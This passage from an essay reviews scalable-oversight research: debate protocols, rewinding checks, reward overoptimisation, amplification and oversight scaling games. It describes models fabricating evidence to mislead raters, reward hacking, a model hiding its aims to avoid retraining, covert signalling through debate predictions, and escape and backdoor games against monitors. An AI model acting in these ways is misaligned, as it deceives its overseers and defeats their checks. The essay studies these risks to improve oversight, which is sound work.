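Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras tried to solve the problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Bob estimates the probability that each part is true, rather than naming the false part, and Alice chooses an estimate to dispute. If she doesn't know where the flaw is, she can't identify the estimate that is badly wrong. This takes away her advantage, but only if the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in Bob's estimates don't change the conclusion. The guarantee is also weaker than the earlier ones, because it holds for most questions rather than for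 each one, and Bob's winning strategy may depend on how Alice chooses to cheat.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, remove both weaknesses with a simpler protocol. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 are wrong. Bob doesn't have to know which, because a random pick from the 66 has at least a one-in-four chance of being wrong. But if Alice says that exactly 50 papers support the claim, a single mistake would overturn it, and Bob might have to check all 50. The rules therefore let him object that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses.

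The measure of sensitivity is the fractional block sensitivity, ρ. If Bob picks parts at random in the best possible way, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one whenever the conclusion is false. ρ is about 4 for the 66 papers and 99 for an argument that needs all 99 of its parts to be true.

Each part may need an argument of its own, so the debate can go down several levels. With d levels, each of Bob's attempts has at least a 1 in ρ^d chance of reaching a false claim that a human can judge directly. If there are five levels, with 99 parts and a ρ of 4 at each, an attempt has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching Alice, and about 3,100 attempts are enough to catch her with 95% probability.

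| Method | Human judgments | Claims the debaters must answer |
|---|---|---|
| People check everything | 9.5 billion | over 9.5 billion |
| Doubly-efficient debate | 1 | over 9.5 billion |
| Random sampling by Bob | about 3,100 | about 1.5 million |

The comparison assumes that people always answer the same question in the same way. Doubly-efficient debate uses the least human labour, but no AI system is likely to write out billions of claims to settle one question. Li and colleagues' protocol needs more human judgments but far less machine work. If Bob predicts those judgments well, he could probably make most of the attempts alone and call the human only when he expects her to disagree with Alice.

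Li and colleagues also prove that their protocol is close to the best possible. If Bob and the judge together can learn about human judgment only by asking for it, or by predicting it one question at a time, they need on the order of ρ^d judgments, and more sensitive arguments require more. In the example above, any method that is right 95% of the time needs at least 922. This limit assumes that human judgment can be queried but not inspected. Li and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could read the code that produces human judgments, but they think relaxing the assumption in another way might allow better protocols.

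They defend the ban on sensitive arguments as natural, because people should be suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy judgments and fails if one of them is wrong. That is reasonable for a review of the evidence on caffeine, and perhaps for the $100,000 question, where a good case for a charity should survive an error in one of its cost estimates. It is much less reasonable for contracts and software. One bad clause in a contract can ruin a company, and one bad line in a program can delete a database. Every part has to be right, so ρ equals the number of parts and the protocol needs as many human judgments as checking them all.

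### True statements with another purpose

An agent can win a debate honestly and still use it to pursue another goal. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that many different sets of true statements can lead to the same correct verdict. The agent chooses which statements to make, their order and their wording. A model that argues correctly for a malaria charity could pick examples that also make the judge think well of a particular government.

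In the 2023 protocol for judges who disagree, Alice's predictions have to be close to the truth but needn't be exact, so she can shift them slightly and still win. The pattern of shifts can carry information about something outside the debate. Small shifts convey very little in each round, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues have the cross-examiner look for shifts that persist across several rounds, which gives the judge more work.

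The argument is theoretical and doesn't show that any model behaves this way, but it affects how to count labour. If a good result is one that serves the principal's interests, the queries that guarantee a correct verdict may not guarantee a good result.

### Checking a model without an honest opponent

Debate needs at least one debater to argue for the truth. That is a strong assumption when the models are being overseen because nobody knows whether they are trustworthy. Two copies of one model might have the same reason to lie, and if neither points out the false step, the judge never sees it.

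Nobody can check every possible computation efficiently without a truthful debater, so researchers restrict which computations they try to check. In *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), Chen, Kalai and Xi suggested checking only ε-robust computations, whose results stay the same when up to a fraction ε of the human answers they rely on are changed. Robustness is closely related to low sensitivity, and it also excludes contracts that one bad clause can ruin.

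*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work of checking by rewinding the AI model, which an overseer can't do to a human witness. The overseer saves the model's state, asks it a question, then restores the saved state and asks a different one. The model has no memory of the first question, so it can't adjust its second answer to fit the first. This fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the overseer doesn't restore.

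The model first commits to an answer for every human judgment in the computation, and to a record of the steps from those answers to the result. It encodes the record so that even one false step would disturb much of it, which lets the overseer detect false steps by checking a few random places. Because the computation is robust, if the steps are right but the result is wrong, more than a fraction ε of the answers must be false. The overseer therefore also compares a random sample of the answers with what people actually say. If ε is 0.3, the chance that t samples all miss the false answers is less than 0.7^t, which is below 5% for nine samples and below one in a trillion for 80.

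In Guan and colleagues' experiment, an image classifier took the place of the human. Each computation showed it many versions of a handwritten digit, with only six pixels visible in each, and took a majority vote on whether the digit was, say, a 5. The largest computations used 2^26 votes, about 67 million. The overseer needed a median of about 76 queries regardless of the computation's size, and the protocol's chance of accepting a wrong result was at most about one in a trillion. The model used about 60 times as much computing as it would take to work out the result directly.

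A factor of 60 is far more than the 1% overhead that Christiano would accept. The factor would be smaller in realistic uses, because the experiment looked up each vote in a table, which takes almost no time. If each vote required running a large model, the votes would account for most of the computation in both methods.

The experiment is a better test of the software than of the idea. Guan and colleagues chose 50 images for which the computation was robust. They also acknowledge that the overseer could have estimated a simple majority without a proof, by sampling about 76 votes herself. The protocol would be useful for computations that do something more complicated with the answers, but they haven't yet tried it on one. The protocol also requires somebody to write down the whole computation in advance, which nobody knows how to do for the $100,000 question.

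### What a query costs in human time

The judge's total work is the number of queries multiplied by the time each one takes, and the theorems limit only the number of queries. A judge can check that 1 AND 0 doesn't give 1 in a second, but might need months of visits to check whether a charity's staff exaggerate their results, even though each is a single judgment.

Irving and colleagues hope that debaters can keep dividing a dispute until what remains is easy to judge. They imagine a proof of several thousand pages, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters agree that a certain object is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that there is only one such functor and that it has only one left adjoint. They disagree about whether the object is therefore unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is could still see that this follows from what they agree on. Mathematics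 is unusually easy to divide, though. An experienced grantmaker's sense of which charities exaggerate may not divide into steps at all, and then answering one query is as hard as answering the original question.

The amount of human work also depends on the number of debates. If training takes 100,000 debates and each ends in a single ten-minute judgment, people spend almost 17,000 hours judging. Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the judge's verdicts and having people judge only some of the debates. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 scheme, people judge only during training. Afterwards, the first model's answer stands unless the second model objects.

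Checking a single step leaves fewer chances for human error. In the tree of 156 short tasks, a mistake by any one worker could spoil the answer. In a cross-examination, the judge decides only one step, so if she has a 99% chance of being right about it, the verdict also has a 99% chance of being right.

But the dishonest debater helps choose which step the judge checks. Suppose the judge would misjudge 1% of the steps in a computation of 2^20 steps. That is more than 10,000 steps, and a dishonest Bob needs only one of them. He can win every time by pointing to a correct step that looks wrong to her, so her average accuracy hardly matters. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open the problem of whether debate can work when the judge is wrong about some of the questions.

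Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, model a human reviewer who makes mistakes. The reviewer questions one AI system about a claim, accepts the claim after enough successful checks and rejects it at the first failure. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to be accepted, but it also gives a true claim another chance to fail by mistake and leaves less effort for each of the other checks. Several small checks can still be better than one large one. In a worked example about multiplying matrices, five small random checks meet the targets for both kinds of error, while redoing the whole multiplication with the same effort does not. The difficulty of each check in that example is assumed, and the study's simulations involved no people.

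The same problem affects the 76 queries. If a human answered them and made a random mistake 1% of the time, an honest model would have no mismatches only 47% of the time. This is easy to fix when the computation is robust. With ε at 0.3, a false result means more than 30% of the model's answers are false, so the overseer would expect at least 23 mismatches in 76. She could allow up to five and still accept a true result more than 99.9% of the time, while accepting a false one less than once in a million.

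Robustness even helps against mistakes that the human makes every time. In a cross-examination, a dishonest debater can win with one step that the judge always gets wrong. But to change a robust result, the model has to give false answers to more than 30% of the questions. If the human is wrong about only 1% of the questions, she will disagree with nearly all of the false answers she samples.

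## Model quality as a resource

Most of the savings in human labour described so far depend on models that can find a false step, predict what a person would say or point her to the right passage. In Q(h, m), m is the quality of those models. Human labour can be roughly measured in hours, but machine learning has no equivalent unit for model quality.

### Three kinds of improvement

Ought divides "better machine learning" into better priors, better inference and better training methods.

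Priors are what a model brings to a task before it processes the evidence. They include relevant knowledge, and ways of representing the world that let the model learn quickly. For example, a model whose priors include the fact that cost figures may leave out donated staff time will look for that omission in a charity's accounts, while a model without this prior would have to learn it from examples.

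Inference is how a model revises its beliefs and makes plans. It is judged against an ideal reasoner who follows the rules of probability exactly. Suppose one in five programmes works, and trials give a positive result for 80% of those that work and 30% of those that don't. After a positive result, the chance that a programme works is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.24), or 40%. A model that answers 80% has all the facts it needs but draws the wrong conclusion from them.

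Better training methods include active learning, in which the learner picks the examples it most needs people to label, and training on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause mistakes. Ought counts such methods as an increase in m only if they don't fundamentally change the learning problem. Without that condition, replacing ratings with debate could also count, and every oversight method would be scalable as long as people kept swapping it for a better one.

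Real systems will probably mix all three, as Ought acknowledges, and there is no fixed rule for converting an amount of one into an equivalent amount of another. A model that knows a lot but reasons poorly may be better than one with the opposite strengths at noticing what a report leaves out, but worse at checking its calculations. The claim that "results improve with m" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies which component improves and how. Christiano makes the same point about AI progress in the Arbital essay.

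### One score for a whole model

People still rank models on a single scale. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors submit a prompt, read answers from two models and vote for the better one. A common way to turn such votes into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor i a strength R_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + exp(−(R_i − R_j)/β)),

where a larger β makes the votes noisier. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

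An arena score is an average over whatever visitors happened to ask. An overseer needs a component for a particular job, and models that do well in general may differ at that job. The score would not show, for example, that reading a debate made GPT-5.2 a more accurate judge but may have made Claude Sonnet 4 a less accurate one, or that GPT-5-mini's confidence was a poor guide to which of its answers people should check.

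The votes also record which answer people prefer, so a model can gain points by seeming better. This matters beyond the rankings, because researchers train models on the same votes, as Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual form of training on ratings.)

### Two methods that don't scale

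Ought criticises two simple methods, copying people's solutions and training on ratings, and neither keeps improving as m increases. Better learning brings copied solutions closer to human quality but not beyond it, and it may do harm in training on ratings.

Wen and colleagues distinguish what the developer wants, such as a correct answer, from what human raters approve of when they have limited time. Both differ from the reward used in training, which usually comes from a reward model that predicts the ratings. The reward model can predict the ratings wrongly, and the raters can misjudge the answer. More ratings help with the first problem, but not with the second if the same trick fools every rater.

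### Optimising against a learned judge

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the first problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models to predict the gold model's preferences, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the score from the gold model first rose and then fell.

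One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. For this method the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would normally write. α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. If α were 1 and β were 0.2 (invented values), the gold score would peak at 1.25, when the reward model picks from about 1,400 answers. With 60,000 answers to pick from, it would fall to 1.16. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then checked it in an experiment with n up to 60,000, so its success there was a real prediction.

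The effect of raising m depended on the component. Larger reward models reached higher gold scores. A larger language model started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but it didn't over-optimise more. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was about the same.

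That is mildly reassuring, but it need not conflict with Christiano's limiting test, which imagines a system that chooses whatever output gets the highest reward, because making a model larger is different from optimising harder. Gao and colleagues varied both, and it was more optimisation that eventually lowered the gold score. They also compared only two sizes of language model, both small by current standards.

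More human work helps as well, though slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. They prove that in a simplified model the gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the spread in quality among possible answers, K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The square root of a logarithm appears because optimisation resembles picking the best of many random draws from a bell curve, and the best draw improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. If σ and p are both 1 and K is large enough not to limit the gain, the gain is at most 3.9 with 1,000 comparisons and 5.4 with a million. At a minute per comparison, going from 17 hours of human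 work to nearly 17,000 raises the maximum gain by 38%.

The experiments fit this well. Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people and trained smaller reward models, with up to 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact curve is uncertain, but growth proportional to M or its square root fit far worse. The pattern held when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels.

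By this account, training on ratings could pass the modest test of never getting worse. K should grow roughly in step with log M, and a developer who stops in time loses nothing by having a larger budget. But the researchers relied on the gold model to tell when true quality began to fall, and nobody has one for the $100,000 question. The gold model also supplied the preferences, so these experiments can't show what happens when the raters are wrong.

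### Raters who approve wrong answers

Wen and colleagues studied that second problem with human evaluators. Their models answered two-choice questions about long passages and wrote programs for algorithmic problems. The evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, which they could run. Training the models on ratings raised the evaluators' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved the correctness of the work.

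People also became worse at recognising mistakes. With a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, evaluators accepted 70.2% of wrong reading answers, up from 46.7%. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. The trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence for wrong answers, and wrote faulty programs that still passed the evaluators' tests. The researchers had found that evaluators ran an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available, rather than using evaluators' ratings directly.

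This became a well-known demonstration of the problem, but the training behind it now looks unreliable. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found what they consider major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking (raising the reward without doing the task better). When they corrected one experiment, the reward hacking disappeared and accuracy rose above 70%. Their corrections included a newer language model, Llama 3.1, but the model alone does not seem to explain the higher accuracy. When they used it but still truncated the text as in the original experiment, the reward hacking disappeared but accuracy stayed near chance.

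The evaluators in the original study accepted those wrong answers, so the study is still evidence that people can be fooled in three minutes, but it is weak evidence that ordinary training produces models that fool them. Chandna and colleagues reran only one experiment, so they haven't shown that the other results would disappear too. They also don't dispute the general claim, and say that optimising for human feedback clearly creates incentives to mislead people, both in theory and in practice.

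In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on ratings raised the share of responses with a perfect score to more than 80%, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, it also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that models rewarded only for changing people's beliefs behaved substantially worse, because the reward favoured whatever shifted beliefs most, honest or not. Their fabrications included both deception and ordinary hallucination.

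The persuasion study also found that explicit guidance about strategy, a better starting model and a reward that took account of how the model persuaded people could together make models both more persuasive and better behaved. This worked even for smaller models. It suggests that Ought's objection applies to a reward that measures only how people react, and that better models can produce better results when the reward is based on more than that. Somebody still has to recognise the bad methods of persuasion to penalise them.

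### A model that helps the reviewer

Raters might recognise more flaws in an answer if another model wrote a critique of it. Suppose the report on the $100,000 makes 400 claims and each takes five minutes to check. Checking them all would take about 33 hours. If a critic model lists 20 doubtful claims, the reviewer can check those in 100 minutes. A better critic would put more of the real errors on the list, so the reviewer would catch more of them in the same time.

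Whether this happens depends on what the reviewer does with the help. AI-written suggestions didn't help the freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers. Search results did help the people who rated Gemini's sentences, and they relied on the assistant too much only when it also showed its verdict. A critique like "the cost estimate is unreliable" is just another verdict, but one like "the table on page 9 gives a different cost" is more like the search results, because the reviewer can check page 9.

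Better models should find more flaws that a person can check. None of those results establishes this, because doing so would require testing the same reviewers with weaker and stronger critics. Reviewers also get no warning about the errors a critic misses, and if the critic is a copy of the model that wrote the report, it may miss the same errors that model tends to make.

### Iterated amplification, round by round

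Iterated amplification uses a model's help to produce better answers, not to judge finished ones. Ought describes the procedure as a loop.

1. Start with a fast model that answers at random.
2. Let a person answer questions with the model's help. This combination is slow, but should do better than the model alone.
3. Train the model to copy the combination's answers quickly.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new model.

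Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, suggest comparing two designs for a city's transit system. Testing the designs in the city would take ten years for each new piece of evidence. Invented figures can illustrate how the loop would handle one part of the question, which design is cheaper to run.

At the start, the model's answers are useless, so the person works without it. She can answer only simple questions, such as how many buses design A needs (40) or what a bus costs to run each year ($300,000). The model learns to copy these answers.

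In the first round, somebody asks her what design A would cost to run each year. She asks the model for the number of buses and the cost per bus, multiplies them, and answers $12 million. After training on many examples like this, the model can give a design's running cost in a single step.

In the second round, she must decide which design is cheaper to run, so she asks the model for the cost of each. It gives $12 million for A and $15 million for B, and she chooses A. The model then learns to make the whole comparison in one step, without writing out the intermediate steps of multiplying and comparing.

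Later rounds could cover construction costs and the passengers each design would serve badly. Somebody would have to weigh a poorly served neighbourhood against a few million dollars. Christiano and colleagues hope the model would learn such value judgments from how the person combines the answers.

The saving in labour could be very large. If she asks five subquestions each time, the model replaces six short human tasks after one round, 31 after two, and 156 after three. The tree that took 39 hours to answer a single question also had 156 tasks, but the trained model would answer at once. People need to demonstrate only how to split questions and combine answers. In the 2018 design, a second model learns to imitate these demonstrations and takes over most of the human's work.

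Christiano and colleagues tried the procedure on five small computing problems, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the person. One problem was to find where an item ends up after up to 63 repetitions of the same shuffle. The algorithm splits the question of where the item is after 32 repetitions into two: where it is after 16, and where an item in that position would be after 16 more. A model trained on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples to learn the five tasks. A model trained with amplification learned them almost as fast from between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, using about twice as much computation per question.

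This shows that the loop can be stable without anyone supplying correct answers to the hard questions. But the whole procedure depends on people being able to split a question about transit or charity into useful parts, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't show that people can do this.

### What is lost in each copy

A better model improves the loop mainly in step 3, where it makes a more accurate copy. Ought hopes that repeating the loop would make full use of any given learning system, and that a better system would allow further progress.

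Errors enter in the same step. In the shuffling experiment, the copy was always less accurate than the combination it learned from. The combination was slightly less accurate on questions at a given level than the copy was on questions one level shallower, because it needed several of the copy's answers to be right.

Suppose every answer depends on two answers from the level below, and each step of work and copying is right 99% of the time. Mistakes then add up as they did in the tree of 156 tasks. Five levels above the bottom, a correct answer requires 63 correct steps, and the model's accuracy is down to 53%. If each step were right 99.9% of the time, accuracy at that level would be 94%. A small improvement in the component makes a large difference to a deep chain of questions. (This assumes independent mistakes that nobody notices. A person who knows roughly what a bus costs would catch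 some of them.)

Christiano and colleagues say that teamwork doesn't have to be efficient, because the model can learn from ten copies working together even if they do only 10% better than one. That is right as long as the model loses less in imitating the team than teamwork gains. If teamwork makes answers 10% better each round and imitation then takes away 5%, answers are about 55% better after ten rounds, but if imitation takes away 10%, they are about 10% worse. More rounds therefore help above some level of model quality and do harm below it. This favours the claim that amplification scales with model quality, m, if a "better" model is only one that learns more accurately.

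### When the component has aims of its own

A more capable model might also pursue something other than what its developers trained it for, in which case a higher m could lower Q. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) distinguishes two ways training can go wrong. The developers might be unhappy with a model that really tried to meet the training objective, which is a failure of outer alignment, or training might produce a model that doesn't try to meet it, which is a failure of inner alignment.

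Amplification mostly addresses the outer problem. With unlimited data and training time, and an infinitely large model, copying would produce a model equivalent to an enormous tree of people consulting one another, and developers might have good reason to trust its answers. Real training stops long before that and selects a model that gives the right answers on the training questions. A model could do so because it is a faithful copy, or because it has other aims and expects to be changed if it shows them. A weak model is unlikely to hide its aims this way successfully, but a stronger one might.

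Hubinger considers adding regular inspections by a person assisted by an earlier version of the model. The new model learns to copy that pair, so the pair should be at least as capable as the model it inspects. But a model that finds a more compact way to do the same work could become more capable than the pair, and even a weaker model might be able to hide its aims.

Ought's three kinds of improvement (better priors, inference and training) don't concern a model's aims, so a component could improve in all three and still be less trustworthy. The essay mentions this possibility only in parentheses, as "more esoteric failure modes" that sophisticated algorithms could run into, and then sets it aside. If Q is defined by the principal's interests, a report that secretly served the model's own aims would at least count as a worse result. But the argument that amplification scales with its components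 assumes that this won't happen.

### Yudkowsky's objections and Christiano's replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubts that amplification could avoid it. MIRI published his criticism in 2018 with Christiano's replies inserted. Yudkowsky warns that he may have misunderstood the proposal.

He starts from the fact that a system made of well-meaning parts needn't be well-meaning itself. His example is a huge organisation whose members each work for one day and pass messages without seeing the whole. They start the day knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening. If the organisation somehow invents an advanced method for training neural networks, no member will understand it or be able to tell whether it serves a good purpose, so their good intentions won't extend to it.

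Christiano replies that he isn't relying on good parts making a good whole. He thinks systems go wrong because something in them optimises for the wrong thing. He wants to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them in a way that adds ability without adding harmful optimisation, and repeat. He accepts that a group of well-meaning agents could still carry out a harmful search, and that amplification would then have failed. He sees this as a disagreement about whether people can break thinking into parts, and suggests testing it on simple tasks where he and Yudkowsky expect different results. That is a sensible way to settle whether such groups can do difficult work, but it is harder to test whether the result is harmless, for the reason Yudkowsky gives next.

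It is much easier to test that a program solves a Rubik's Cube than to show that it does nothing else, such as sending hidden phone signals through the computer's memory. Yudkowsky thinks an exact copy of a trustworthy person would avoid this difficulty, since it would have her properties and no others, and he finds this the most interesting idea in the proposal. But the guarantee may vanish quickly as copies become less exact. A copy of Christiano that differed only in being slightly less clever would be fairly safe, but a copy that people merely can't tell from a human could have any property that people can't detect.

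Copying a person exactly is also harder than performing the same task well. Yudkowsky points out that it would be easier to build a program that beats the Go master Shūsaku than one whose moves a scholar couldn't distinguish from Shūsaku's. A learner that could copy people that closely would have to be extremely capable, so it would already be dangerous if it had aims of its own. Developers would then need a trustworthy powerful AI before they could start the procedure meant to produce one.

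Christiano agrees that perfect copies aren't plausible but says his plan doesn't need them. He would accept copies that make plenty of mistakes, as long as none of the mistakes amounts to working towards a harmful goal. To get such copies, he wants what he calls informed oversight, in which a smarter overseer has some access to the weaker model's internal workings so that it can recognise an action with a hidden purpose. He also wants techniques for finding the situations in which a model would behave worst, or for proving that there are none. He considers both problems hard, and says he would largely give up hope for the approach if he were convinced that either was impossible.

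Safeguards against a bad component could also use up the labour that amplification was meant to save. Yudkowsky recalls an earlier idea of training a million different predictors and comparing them with real people to expose the dishonest ones. He estimates, without much confidence, that this might take 14 million samples, each requiring a person to think for a day, or more than 38,000 years of human thought in total. Christiano believes a small, fixed number of samples per bad predictor would be enough, but has become pessimistic about the idea for other reasons. He agrees a millionfold slowdown would be unacceptable, and thinks even a tenfold one would almost certainly doom the approach.

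By the end, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree less about which problems exist than about how hard they are. Christiano calls Yudkowsky's objections legitimate difficulties but thinks most of them would apply to any other approach too. Yudkowsky suspects that amplification can't produce a powerful, trustworthy AI unless people already have one. Christiano's answer supports a narrower claim about amplification's ability to scale than the one Ought makes. Better components will improve amplification's results only if informed oversight and the search for worst cases also improve, and he doesn't claim to have solved either.

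## When the overseen system improves as well

Progress in machine learning gives overseers better tools, but it also gives them stronger systems to oversee. This leads to the objection to Ought's definition that a method's results can improve with h and m on a fixed set of tasks while people get worse every year at overseeing the newest system.

Suppose reviewers use an AI tool to check reports on the $100,000 question (all figures invented). Last year they caught 60% of the errors. With this year's tool, they would catch 80% of those in last year's reports. But a more capable model wrote this year's reports, its errors are subtler, and the reviewers catch only 50% of them. Their method is better on any given report, but it hasn't kept pace with the system they are checking.

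Q(h, m) can't express this because it leaves out the strength of the overseen system. If s stands for that strength, the quality of the results is Q(h, m, s). Ought's definition covers the case where h and m rise and s stays the same. A method keeps pace if Q doesn't fall when m and s rise together and people put in the same number of hours. This is close to Christiano's durability sense, although he allows the work to grow somewhat.

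A defender of the definition can reply that Q measures results, not the share of errors caught. Suppose the reviewers missed eight of the 20 errors in each report last year and miss five of ten this year. The owner gets better advice even though the checking has got worse. This reply works if the errors are honest mistakes, which a better system should make less often, but it fails if the system is trying to mislead her. A more capable system won't necessarily lie less often, and one well-hidden lie about where the money should go could do more damage than eight wrong figures.

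*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which is about companies that use AI to do AI research, defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved. If a company needed 70 units of oversight last year and achieved 60, and this year it needs 100 and achieves 80, its oversight has improved by a third but its gap has doubled. Better tools don't guarantee better oversight, because a company may decide that using them takes too much time or money.

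The gap can grow even if most research effort goes into oversight. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models research labour that grows with AI capability and is split between oversight and further capability. In one example, oversight's share starts at zero, reaches 90% once capability has grown a hundredfold, and reaches 99% at ten thousandfold. This shift is just enough to prevent a runaway explosion in capability. Yet in the long run oversight grows only about as fast as the square root of capability, so a hundredfold increase in capability comes with roughly a tenfold increase in oversight.

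This happens because the example assumes that oversight research gets harder quickly as it advances. It also treats the ratio of oversight to capability as the measure of whether oversight is adequate, which the paper acknowledges is a modelling assumption. The model therefore can't predict whether oversight will fall behind, but it shows that a large budget alone wouldn't guarantee that oversight keeps up. The paper recommends measuring how quickly oversight research gets harder.

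### Oversight as a game between two models

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure whether overseers keep pace. They had 14 language models play games in which an overseer (the "Guard") tries to stop an opponent (the "Houdini") from getting away with something. Models played both roles and received a separate Elo score for each, since a good detective needn't be a good liar. In the Elo version of the formula for Chatbot Arena votes, an overseer with score E_G beats an opponent with score E_H with probability

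1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

An overseer 400 points behind therefore wins 1/11 of the time, or about 9%.

They then compared these scores with each model's general score on Chatbot Arena. They expected a curve with two plateaus. A model too weak to play the game gains nothing from a small improvement in general ability. Past some threshold, its score in the game rises linearly with its general score, at a rate that depends on the game and the role. Eventually the model plays as well as anyone can, and further ability makes no difference.

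"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" first tests its predicted curve, which relates a model's general capability to its score at a specific task, on a simple counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The player who starts can always win by saying 1 and then bringing the total to 6, 11 and 16. The models wrote programs to play the game, and their scores followed the predicted curve, levelling off once models had found the winning strategy. Some of the weaker models fitted the curve less well, possibly because the arena votes used to measure general capability partly reflect what people like.

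On the straight part of the curve, an overseer that gains general points does better against any fixed opponent as long as its slope is positive. If both sides gain the same number of general points, the overseer's slope must be at least as steep as the opponent's to keep its chance of winning from falling.

Suppose the two sides are evenly matched, and each general point adds half a point to the overseer's score in the game and a full point to the opponent's. Both then improve by 200 general points. The improved overseer beats the original opponent 64% of the time, up from 50%, but beats the improved opponent only 36% of the time.

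### Results in four games

Engels and colleagues used four games to represent oversight. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the player secretly working against them. In debate, the judge is the overseer and the debaters are the opponents. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and another inspects the program. In Wargames, one model plays an AI system trying to escape a company's control, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates and decides who won.

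| Game | Overseer's score as general ability rises | Opponent's score as general ability rises | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises more steeply | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises slightly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The last column estimates the overseer's chance of success against a system 400 Chatbot Arena points stronger, using the best number of intermediate overseers. By the slope test, overseers keep pace in three of the games and fall behind in Backdoor Code. The researchers' online summary, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, describes the Wargames results slightly differently, with both sides improving but overseers improving faster. Overseers keep pace in Wargames on either account.

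An overseer can improve faster than the system it oversees and still be far behind it, so a steeper slope doesn't guarantee good oversight. The estimates in the last column are low even for Mafia and Wargames. Debate's 51.7% is much higher, but it is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. In the other games, a player who acts at random almost never wins, so a success rate of 10% is well above chance.

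The flat line for debaters is less surprising given that a stronger model argues better both for the truth and against it, so its extra ability partly cancels out. The result comes from 20 questions designed to test truthfulness. Two other sets of 20 questions gave a similar pattern, but on a set of yes-or-no reading questions, neither judges nor debaters improved much with general ability.

Backdoor Code has the most worrying slopes, but their steepness seems to reflect better programming rather than better concealment. Stronger opponents produced more hidden flaws that worked, but overseers found these no harder to detect than working flaws from weaker opponents. The slopes might therefore flatten once models can reliably produce working code. The flaws were also simpler than real ones, and people would often have found them obvious.

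Engels and colleagues recommend designing oversight games in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from intelligence than the opponent does. This is sensible when a developer can choose the game, as when a company wants advice on a yes-or-no question and can set up a debate. But a company whose AI writes software has to check that software, even if the opponent gains more from intelligence than the overseer does.

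### A chain of trusted models

A trusted model could oversee a much stronger system through a chain of models, each overseeing one slightly stronger than itself. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain works is the product of the chances at each step.

Let G be the general gap, the number of Chatbot Arena points between the first overseer and the final system. Let D be the domain gap, which is how far the final system's score as an opponent exceeds the first overseer's score as an overseer. If both slopes are 1 and the chain has n equal steps, the opponent's lead at each step is

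D − G + G/n,

and the whole chain succeeds with probability

(1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400))^(−n).

Suppose the general gap is 400 points and the domain gap is zero. The first overseer and the final system are then evenly matched, so overseeing the final system directly succeeds 50% of the time. With one model in between, the first overseer faces an opponent 200 points weaker than the final system and succeeds 76% of the time. The intermediate model is 200 points better at overseeing than the first overseer, so it also has a 76% chance of succeeding against the final system. Both steps succeed about 58% of the time (0.76 × 0.76).

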